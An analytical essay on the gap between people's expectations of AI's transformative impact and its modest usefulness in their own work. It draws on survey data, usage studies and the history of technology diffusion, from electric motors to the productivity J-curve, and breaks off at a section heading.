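# Why People Expect AI to Transform the World but Find It Less Useful in Their Own Work

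## The two judgements and how both can be true

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material in response to instructions in ordinary language. It became a mass product after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week by January 2026. Many people expect AI to change the economy and society a great deal, for good or ill, but say that it helps them only modestly with their own work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

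A hypothetical compliance officer at a regional insurance company follows the news and expects AI to find new drugs and eliminate many office jobs, perhaps including those of people she knows. In a normal week she uses a chatbot twice, once to make a stern letter more polite and once to summarise a forty-page regulation. She still reads the regulation herself because she has to sign the filing. If a pollster called, she would say that AI will transform the world and that it is somewhat useful to her.

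Her habits are common enough to have puzzled people in the technology business. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, the analyst Benedict Evans asked why so few weekly users come back every day if the technology is life-changing. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he cited OpenAI's own figures, which show that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Evans takes this to mean that most people use it a couple of times a week at most, and concludes that "it hasn't changed their life". Fewer than 1,000 messages a year could mean a nine-message conversation twice a week, but it could equally mean a couple of quick questions every day, so the figure is stronger evidence of light use than of infrequent use.

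### Chatbots and agents

The compliance officer uses a chatbot. She types a question or an instruction, the AI model generates a reply, and she does any further work herself. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little human input. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues describe agents as tools to which people delegate work, and which can inspect files, run commands, use other software and create or change documents on their own. The officer could give an agent the new regulation and a folder of company policies, ask for every clause that conflicts with the new rules, and come back later to a set of marked-up drafts.

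The difference matters to the puzzle because much of the news she reads is about agents, while all of her own experience is with a chatbot. Use of agents is also growing quickly from a small base. Johnston and colleagues analysed usage records of Codex, OpenAI's agent, and found that active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people outside software development. Over the same months, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

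### Four questions inside one

"How good is AI?" can be a question about what AI can do, how useful it is to one person, how much people use it, or how it affects the economy. The answer to one of these questions can change without the others changing.

Capability is what AI can do, and researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers that someone can grade. Individual usefulness is how much AI helps one person do their own work now, after subtracting the time and effort spent asking, checking and correcting. The officer's summary may have been faultless and still have saved her nothing, because she had to read the regulation anyway. Adoption is whether and how often a person or firm uses AI, and depth of use is how demanding the tasks they give it are. The officer has adopted AI, but her depth of use is shallow. Any effect on the economy would appear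 in output, pay, employment and total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, puts similar distinctions in order. Methods and capabilities come first, then products, then early adoption, and finally adaptation, when people and institutions change what they do. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. One company builds a new language model, another turns it into a better legal research tool, and law firms then have to adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan stresses that the gap between models and products is large, and that people cannot judge whether a product is useful from tests of a model.

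The officer's lukewarm opinion is not evidence that the technology is weak. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick tested Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. From a single prompt, and as far as he could tell without public instructions to go on, it worked out how to control a small USB keyboard with light-up keys and wrote six games for it. When he told it to start a business that would need twenty minutes of his time a month, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about park and water projects before they go out to bid. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to fill the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the AI could run the business. OpenAI says its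 GPT-6 Astra model can also do more routine office work, including filling out online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar and drafting research summaries.

The gaps in what AI can do are harder to describe than they used to be. Mollick also asked Fable to rebuild a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He thinks the result would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was tedious, the next was a children's game with bells to ring, and he had to point out each fault himself. Researchers call this uneven boundary of ability the jagged frontier, because AI can do one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to people.

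This kind of unevenness can keep a strong system from being very useful. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results as they would an employee's. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. They count that as failure, because someone who knows the job would still have to check each output and fix every mistake. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard.

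### How both judgements can be correct

Suppose AI affects 10% of a worker's 40-hour week and cuts the time those tasks take by a quarter. Four hours of work then take three, saving one hour, or 2.5% of the week. An hour scattered over several days is easy to overlook, but across a million workers it adds up to a million hours a week, the working time of 25,000 full-time people.

Something close to this has already happened in the United States, if workers' own reports are right. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that AI saved about 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, or a little over 50 minutes of a 40-hour week. That average counts people who did not use AI as saving nothing. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults had used it for work in the previous week. Users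 must therefore have saved more than the average, a little over two hours each if they work the same hours as everyone else.

Adding up small savings only partly explains how both judgements can be true. Across a million workers, the total hours saved are large, but the saving is still 2.5%. That is worth a great deal of money, though it is not a second industrial revolution, and it increases output only if people spend the saved hour working. For the sort of change the compliance officer has in mind, AI would have to help with more of her work, save a larger share of the time on it, or both. If it halved the time she spent on 60% of her week's work, she would save twelve hours and would certainly notice.

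Gains also vary widely between workers. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported working 3.8% less on average. About half of them saved almost no time, a small group saved more than 20%, and a few spent longer on their work, probably because learning and prompting took effort. Gains may therefore be concentrated in a few occupations, and programming is the obvious candidate. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, noticed in December 2025 that he was delegating 80% of his code to an agent. He said, "I don't think a normal person actually realizes that this happened."

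The same can be true of whole firms. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that the same employee produced more after taking up new AI tools. However, agent hours measure effort rather than value, and Anthropic is an AI company that has rebuilt its work around its own product. Even there, people have become the bottleneck, because non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents write.

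AI gains concentrated in a few occupations can still matter to people outside them, who use what those occupations produce. If AI speeds up drug research or chip design, the staff of an insurance office in another city eventually use the resulting drugs and chips. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* on a version of this view. They expect AI's impact to become even less evenly distributed, so they test chip design, biology and cybersecurity and leave out government and real estate. The survey answers about Nobel-level discoveries and one's own job are also easy to reconcile this way, since few jobs consist of making such discoveries.

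The large effects may also lie in the future. Such technologies usually need complementary changes (new skills, workflows, data and organisation) before they bring much benefit, so a worker who adds a chatbot to an unchanged job would see little of it. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Low-quality output can also delay the benefit. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because one model now produces an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. On their account, AI helps only modestly with a task while a person has to repair every output, then helps much more once the output is good enough to accept.

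The claim that AI's productivity gains will come later is hard to refute. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* reports that roughly 95% of the sentences about productivity that mention AI in company earnings calls concern future gains. Total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Executives would talk about future gains if those gains were coming, but they might also do so if they were not.

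Finally, AI can transform a person's life without being useful to them. Usefulness is what someone gets from their own use of a tool, but employers, competitors and criminals can use it too. One respondent in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a technical support specialist in the United States, lost a job because the company wanted an AI system to do it. All of the respondents were Claude users, so this person may well have found AI useful for something, but the harm came from someone else's use of it. The same use can also both help and harm a person. An Israeli lawyer who saves time by reviewing contracts with AI told the interviewer they feared losing the ability to read without it.

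Surveys of workers are likely to miss some of this. The companies in *Working with AI* reported few layoffs but said they were hiring less. A graduate whom a firm would have hired in an earlier year has no job there in which to judge whether AI is useful, and the firm's existing employees may truthfully report that it has changed little for them.

### How one of them can be wrong

The expectation of great change may be partly hype. The companies that sell AI benefit when people believe in it, and they supply many of the arguments. OpenAI describes a "capability overhang", the difference between what AI models can do and what most people use them for, and urges countries to close it by using AI more. That warning is also advertising, as heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out, and AI may not be ready for use everywhere. Evans suspects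 that OpenAI talks of a gap to avoid admitting that it does not yet have a product that clearly fits what people need. Benchmarks can also mislead without anyone intending it. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

People may equally be underrating what AI could do for them because their experience of it is out of date. The programmer Simon Willison points out that ChatGPT's voice mode has run on a much older and weaker model than the one behind OpenAI's best products, though users would naturally expect the voice version to be the smartest. Someone who hears it get a simple question wrong learns little about an agent that can spend an hour restructuring a large body of code. Paying customers can also miss most of what they pay for. OpenAI reports that, among people on the same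 paid plan, users at the 95th percentile use seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user, and that 19% of active users of its business version had never tried data analysis. Evans doubts that better models would do much for someone who cannot think of anything to ask, and suggests that the chat window itself may be the wrong product for the job.

People may also overestimate or underestimate their personal gains. Bick and colleagues ask users how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI, which users have to imagine. The compliance officer might count the reading she felt she had skipped but forget the time she spent checking, or she might leave out the polite letter because it took only a minute.

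More than one of these explanations can hold for the same person. They do differ in what researchers should expect to find:

| Explanation | What one would expect to observe if it holds |
|---|---|
| Small gains add up | Most users save a little time, and the total is visible in national hours or output |
| Gains are concentrated | A minority of workers, mostly in a few occupations, report very large gains while many users report none |
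| Gains come later | Benefits grow as firms reorganise, and productivity responds with a delay |
| AI replaces or harms people who get no use from it | Hiring or pay falls in exposed occupations, whatever the workers in them say about usefulness |
| Hype | Models that score well on benchmarks keep failing at real work, and promised gains keep receding |
| Outdated experience | The same person rates AI much more highly after using a current agent on their own work |
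| Misjudged personal gains | Timed work gives a different answer from people's own estimates |

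## What surveys find about AI's effect on the world and on oneself

Pollsters can look for the gap directly by asking the same people about AI's effect on society and on their own lives. In February 2026, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, once for society and once for them personally (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

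| Expected impact over 20 years | On society | On themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 40% | 31% |
| Positive | 16% | 23% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 27% |
| Not sure | 13% | 19% |

Americans are more negative about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by 24 percentage points for society and by 8 for the respondent's own life. Even so, a majority may well have given the same answer to both questions. The totals in the table are possible if only about 13% of respondents answered the two differently, though the real share is probably higher because people who moved in opposite directions cancel out.

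Across age groups, more people expect AI to have a negative effect on society than on themselves. Among adults under 30, the figures are 48% and 37%, and among those aged 50 and over, they are 37% and 28%. Younger adults use chatbots much more and are more pessimistic about both effects, so familiarity with the tools does not seem to make people optimistic.

People are more positive about the chatbots they use. In the same survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots help their productivity, 5% said that chatbots hurt it, and 14% said that they do neither. The remaining half do not use chatbots, so about six in ten users report some help and one in ten report some harm. These answers are consistent with the table above because the productivity question is about a tool that someone uses today, while the 20-year questions cover every kind of AI and everyone who uses it.

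### Jobs in general and one's own job

The gap is much wider on questions about jobs. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, 79% of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026) reports a separate Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026, in which 18% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their own job within five years.

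Gallup asked all adults, including students and retired people, about the country's jobs over ten years, but asked only employees about their own jobs, over five years. Subtracting the 18% from the 79% therefore doesn't show that about 60% of Americans think AI will take only other people's jobs.

A bigger problem is that the two questions are about different events. If AI removed one job in twenty, everyone who had expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would the 95% of workers who had expected to keep theirs. Total employment can also fall without anyone being dismissed, if employers stop replacing people who retire. The 18% figure is therefore high, because the United States would lose nearly one job in five if all those workers were right. Most of them are far from certain, though. In most of Gallup's surveys since 2023, only 3% to 4% of workers have called losing their job "very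 likely", Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, allows a cleaner comparison because it asked about both jobs in general and respondents' own jobs. 70% of adults thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities for people, as did 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers. Yet only 30% of the 800 employed respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. At least four workers in ten must therefore have expected fewer opportunities in general without worrying much about their own job. Concern is not quite the same as prediction, however, since someone two years from retirement might expect their job to disappear and not mind.

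People seem more likely to expect AI to hurt their own job prospects when surveys ask about a longer period. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 32% of US workers expected AI to mean fewer job opportunities for themselves in the long run. Its companion study, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) found that 37% of workers in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their job in the next ten years.

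| Source | Who answered | What they expected or feared | Horizon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US adults | Fewer US jobs | 10 years | 79% |
| Quinnipiac University | US adults | Fewer job opportunities for people | None given | 70% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Fewer US jobs | 20 years | 64% |
| Jacobs | Workers in four countries | Loss of own job to AI or automation | 10 years | 37% |
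| Pew Research Center | US workers | Fewer opportunities for themselves | Long run | 32% |
| Quinnipiac University | Employed US adults | Own job becoming obsolete | None given | 30% |
| Kemp | US employees | Loss of own job to AI or automation | 5 years | 18% |

Every personal figure in the table is lower than every general one, so the gap does not depend on one pair of questions. But its size depends on the wording. It is about 60 points between the two Gallup surveys and 30 to 40 points where the questions match better.

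Workers' fears for their own jobs changed little at first. In 2019, 13% told Gallup that technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, and 14% said so in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Those fears have since grown faster. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of workers concerned for their own job rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, while the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

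Makridis found that workers who use AI daily or several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their job as those who use it a few times a month or year. Some of that difference probably comes from their occupations, because workers are also more fearful when AI can do more of their tasks. But a tool that does much of someone's work is very useful to them, at least until their employer realizes it could replace them.

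The gap between people's general and personal answers may come partly from optimism about themselves and partly from knowing their own jobs better than other people's. A nurse knows in detail which parts of her job a computer could not do, but most of what she knows about the rest of the labour market comes from the news.

### Differences between countries

Most of these polls are American, and the American pattern does not hold everywhere. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2025. In four of the six countries, more people expected generative AI to improve their own lives than to make them worse. People were often more hopeful for themselves than for society, but pessimists about society clearly outnumbered optimists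 in only three countries, including the United States.

Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in June and July 2026 with the polling organisation More in Common and support from Google DeepMind. British and American workers saw AI as a greater threat to society than to themselves, while Danish workers and, even more strongly, Indian workers saw it as a greater threat to themselves. The comparison uses two scores. The personal score averages four answers, on how likely AI is to replace the respondent's job, how likely it is to change that job significantly, and how it will affect the quality and the number of jobs in their industry. The societal score averages five answers about AI's effect on the country's job quality, job numbers, economy and politics, and on the country generally.

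The Danish result reflects how little Danes worry about their country, not any special fear for their own jobs. Of the four nationalities, they were the least afraid that AI would replace them, and more of them expected AI to help the economy than to harm it. The Indian results are harder to interpret because Jacobs could reach only people online. Of those respondents, 77% were graduates and 84% did white-collar work, so their answers are weak evidence about Indian workers as a whole.

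The personal score is also flawed because it counts workers as threatened even if they expect AI to change their job significantly for the better, whereas the societal answers all concern whether things will get better or worse. Part of the reversal may therefore reflect an expectation of change rather than harm. Comparisons between countries on the same score are more reliable because Jacobs asked everyone the same questions. They suggest that national mood strongly influences how people think AI will affect society. In Britain, for example, only 14% of people expect AI's economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens.

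### How large an effect people expect

Almost all of these questions are about whether AI's effect will be good or bad, or whether it will eliminate jobs, not how large the effect will be. Someone who expects AI to end poverty and someone who expects slightly better weather forecasts can both answer "positive". If people think AI will transform the world but matter little to them, answers to good-or-bad questions might not show it at all.

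In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults how large an impact the use of AI in the workplace would have over the next 20 years. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) reports that 62% expected a major impact on workers generally and 56% expected one on the US economy, but only 28% expected one on themselves. Roughly half expected a minor impact on themselves or none. So at least a third of respondents expected a major impact on workers generally but not on themselves.

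This result is closer to the puzzle than anything in the 2026 questions about whether AI is good or bad, but part of the difference arises because Pew asked all adults, including those without jobs. A retired person can sensibly expect workplace AI to transform other people's work without affecting their own life. The poll is also old enough that few respondents could have used a chatbot at work, so their answers about themselves were forecasts about a technology they had not tried.

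In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 21% of respondents said that AI affects their day-to-day life a lot, 29% said some, 30% only a little and 17% not at all. The share answering "a lot" was also 21% in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, even though AI use rose between the two polls. The share who had used AI to research topics that interested them rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%.

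This has at least two possible explanations. The new users may be using AI for small things, like the compliance officer's polite letter, which don't add up to a large effect on anyone's day. Or, as AI becomes familiar, people may need a bigger effect before they call it large, so what felt like a large effect in 2025 felt normal a year later. The answers to Quinnipiac's question don't show which is right. The question also covers both good and bad effects, so someone whose inbox is full of AI-written spam could truthfully answer "a lot", and 55% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

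In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed a small group of students and staff at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany. They ran the survey three times between January and July 2025, following the timetable in their methods paper, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Culture* (2025). Respondents rated AI's influence on how they work from 1 to 8, both now and in two to five years. The average rating was 4.9 for the present and 6.2 for the future in the first survey, 4.7 and 6.1 in the second, and 5.0 and 5.9 in the third. In all three surveys, respondents expected AI to influence their work more than it already did, by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

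Hümmer and colleagues think that expectations were moving closer to experience as people got used to AI. That may be true, but the samples are too small to show it. Only 21, 36 and 23 people took part in the three surveys, some of them joined or left between surveys, and individual answers varied by about two points on either side of the average. With so few people, chance alone could easily move an average by 0.4 points.

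The group's rating of AI's present influence on their work barely changed, from 4.9 to 5.0, although daily use rose from 52% to 96% in six months. Quinnipiac's much larger American samples also showed use growing without an increase in perceived impact. Gallup's workplace surveys find modest gains more often than transformation. In organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees in Kemp's survey said it had improved productivity, but only about one in ten strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

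### Experts and the public

AI experts expect much more good from AI than the public does. In 2024, Pew surveyed more than 5,000 US adults and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. More experts also thought AI would improve how people do their jobs (73% vs. 23%) and the economy (69% vs. 21%).

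Fewer jobs overall were expected by 39% of experts and 64% of the public. But experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%). The survey predates the AI agents now in use, and some experts may have changed their minds since.

Experts presumably know more about what AI can do, but they have unusual jobs. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI researchers and developers and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Most of the practitioners used chatbots and specialised coding models at work, while fewer than 30% of the public respondents used any AI at work. Loakman and Lin recruited people through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the percentages do not represent either group. The results still fit the idea that gains are concentrated in a few occupations.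 An AI researcher who predicts that AI will improve how people work may be thinking of work that is mostly coding.

Experts could also be optimistic because they have a financial interest in AI, but Pew's figures give this only limited support. Among experts in private companies, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of those at universities, who may have financial interests too. The gap between male experts (63%) and female experts (36%) was much larger, so any figure for what experts think depends heavily on who is in the sample.

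Experts and the public disagreed even more about productivity. In 2024, Pew found that 74% of experts but only 17% of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to make people more productive over the next 20 years. Far more Americans expected it to reduce the number of jobs, which complicates the idea that the public expects AI to greatly improve the world. In February 2026, 30% of adults told Pew that chatbots already helped their own productivity. That is a larger share than had been confident in 2024 that AI would make people more productive, though the 2026 figure includes people who said chatbots helped only a little.

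## What the theory and history of technology diffusion predict

Surveys record people's opinions while AI is still spreading. Research on how new tools spread dates back to at least the 1940s, when Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross studied how Iowa farmers took up hybrid seed corn. The switch took more than ten years, and in the early years most farmers planted the new corn on only part of their land. They had adopted it only partially, as the compliance officer has adopted AI.

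### How new technologies spread

The sociologist Everett Rogers drew on more than 500 studies of how innovations spread for his book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). The share of people using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, because few people have tried the technology and can tell others about it. It then rises quickly and levels off when few people are left to persuade.

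Rogers sorted people by when they adopt an innovation. The first 2.5% are innovators, who can absorb the loss if it fails. The next 13.5% are early adopters, whose opinions others follow. Then come the early majority (34%), the more sceptical late majority (34%) and the laggards (16%). Rogers defined the groups by these percentages, which are shares of everyone who eventually adopts, a total nobody knows in advance. About 39% of employed Americans use generative AI for work in a given week. This year's new users belong to the early majority if nearly all workers end up using it, but they are laggards if use stops at 45%.

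The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

share of users at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the final share of workers who use the technology, r sets how fast use grows at the start, and m is the time at which use reaches half of K. Suppose two technologies start with 1% of workers and have the same r, 0.7 a year, but one will end up with 90% of workers and the other with 20%.

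| Year | Use if the final share is 90% | Use if the final share is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 38.6% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 83.2% | 19.7% |

For the first three years, the difference between the two would fall within an ordinary survey's margin of error of two or three points. The fivefold growth in users of OpenAI's Codex in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how many people will eventually delegate work to agents. A better or cheaper product can also raise the final share.

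Rogers also proposed five attributes that affect how fast a technology spreads. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations*, a reference page from Newcastle University, stresses that people's perception of these attributes is what counts. Relative advantage is whether the technology seems better than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, experience and needs. Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use. Trialability is whether people can experiment with it on a small scale, and observability is how easily others can see the results.

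Chatbots and agents score very differently on these attributes, though any such scores are rough judgements:

| Attribute | Chatbot, for single questions | Agent, for whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Medium: replies are fast, but checking them can use up the time saved | High in programming, uncertain in most other work |
| Compatibility | High: it feels like sending a message or searching the web | Low: it needs access to company files, and someone still has to answer for the result |
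| Complexity | Low: anyone who can type can start | High: the user has to specify a long task and judge a long result |
| Trialability | High: a trial is often free and takes a minute | Medium: a fair trial takes real work and real data |
| Observability | Low: colleagues rarely see a better-worded letter being written | Medium: a finished program or report is easy to show |

Rogers's theory fits the quick spread of chatbots, which do well on the attributes that get people to start using a technology. It also fits a slower spread of agents outside programming. People may reject even an innovation with a large advantage if it is incompatible with their beliefs. Rogers described a two-year campaign to persuade people in Los Molinos, a village in Peru, to boil their drinking water. It largely failed, partly because the villagers thought of boiled water as something for sick people.

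### Why someone uses a tool at work

Information systems researcher Fred Davis developed the technology acceptance model, which uses two beliefs to predict whether someone will use a system at work. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the system will improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is the belief that it will take little effort. In two studies published in 1989, with 152 users and four computer programs, perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people reported using a program and at 0.85 with how much they expected to use it. Ease of use correlated less strongly, at 0.45 and 0.59.

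Davis's model leaves out a technology's possible effects on the world. Someone may be certain that AI will cure cancer and still have no reason to use a chatbot if it wouldn't help with their own work. So the model would predict a gap between high expectations and light use.

But the model leaves out a good deal. Davis measured how much people used a program, not how demanding their work with it was. Employers can ban or require a tool whatever their staff believe. Later models that Davis helped develop added social pressure and organisational support. Beliefs about usefulness may also be out of date, as when someone judges AI by an old voice assistant. Usefulness depends partly on how other people have arranged the work, so better prompts would not help the compliance officer much while she still has to sign the filing.

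### Electric motors in factories

For a similar reason, factory owners got little benefit from electric motors for decades. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that all the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and that a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

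Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883. For years, most put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The power was often cleaner and steadier, and it could come from a distant dam, but work on the factory floor went on as before.

Engineers then tried group drive, which gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The largest benefits came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order that materials passed through them. Managers could rearrange one department without stopping the others.

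By Devine's figures, steam engines still provided around 80% of the power for driving machinery in 1900, and electric motors provided 78% in 1929. Output per hour worked in manufacturing grew 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterward. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for 40 years, began to rise. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, found that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

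David and Wright argue that electricity was slow to change manufacturing mainly because the old factories still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable. Electricity was also expensive at first. Its real price fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that owners may have struggled to work out what a factory designed around electricity would look like.

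Electricity does not explain all of the 1920s productivity surge. War and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. David and Wright think that electrification and these labor market changes reinforced each other, because skilled, settled workers could make better use of the new machines. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) points out that the original returns of the US manufacturing census no longer exist, so economists have had trouble comparing individual factories that did and did not electrify. That makes it hard to separate the effect of electrification from that of higher wages.

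### Computers and the Solow paradox

Computers raised the same puzzle in the 1980s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." From 1988 to 1996, US output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year, compared with about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, sorted economists' explanations for why computers had raised measured productivity so little into three kinds. Some economists thought the statistics missed real gains, others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers, and others, including David, thought the gains were real but would require a long and costly transition. He said enthusiasts had "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, because they saw the distant future clearly but not the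 obstacles in front of them. Disappointment could then lead people to make the opposite mistake and dismiss the technology altogether.

David's account of the office computer will sound familiar to chatbot users. Personal computers let people produce more and better-looking letters, but writing one now involved company templates, backups and calls to technical support. Owning a computer could cost a business ten times the purchase price. Most firms started with the uses that required the least reorganisation, which improved individual documents without changing how groups worked together.

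He also used the S-curve to explain why productivity gains come late. If a new method cuts costs by a fixed percentage wherever firms use it, productivity grows fastest when the most firms are switching, around the middle of the curve. The peak in growth comes slightly after the middle because each further saving is a larger share of costs that have already fallen. A technology can therefore double its share of firms, from 1% to 2%, and hardly affect national productivity.

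Computers did eventually show up in the productivity statistics. US output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019). But growth fell back to 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, and the economist Robert Gordon regards the faster decade as a one-off. Computers are therefore a precedent for a delayed rise in productivity growth that lasts only about ten years.

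### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) turns the idea of a costly transition into a model of general purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. These technologies require complementary changes, which are investments because they cost money now and pay off later, but accountants and government statisticians record very few of these changes as assets.

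Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a week. The firm assigns ten of them to clean up its data, rewrite its procedures and train their colleagues to use AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls 10%, although the ten people are building something valuable. Two years later, all 100 employees are back in production and make 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, but part of that rise is the return on work that nobody counted as investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, forming a J shape.

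The model has a formula for the error in measured growth:

true growth − measured growth = h × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here h is the number of hidden dollars that firms spend for each recorded dollar of investment in the technology, and s is recorded investment as a share of output. If h is 2, s is 1%, and investment grows by 40% a year while the stock of equipment and software grows by 20%, measured growth is too low by 2 × 1% × (40% − 20%), or 0.4 percentage points. If s later reaches 3%, with investment growing by 5% a year and the stock by 10%, measured growth is too high by 0.3 points. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears.

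The dip in this model is therefore a measurement error for most of its duration, and the economy may be doing better than it looks. But adopting AI still takes workers time and effort, so someone who spends months cleaning data and attending training could reasonably tell a pollster that AI hasn't helped much yet.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated in the published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* that counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software would raise the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. In the 2018 version, they calculated that explaining the whole slowdown in US economic growth would take about $107 billion a year in hidden AI investment, roughly three to four times what companies were then recording as AI investment. They considered that ratio plausible for 2017 but thought earlier AI spending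 had been too small to explain much of the slowdown.

The weak point is how they estimate h. Nobody observes hidden investment directly, so they infer it from share prices. If investors value software-heavy firms at far more than their recorded assets, the model treats much of the difference as hidden capital. But investors can be wrong, and in a stock market bubble the same method would attribute inflated share prices to valuable reorganisation that never happened. This is a serious problem for anyone applying it to AI companies today.

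### How well the comparison fits AI

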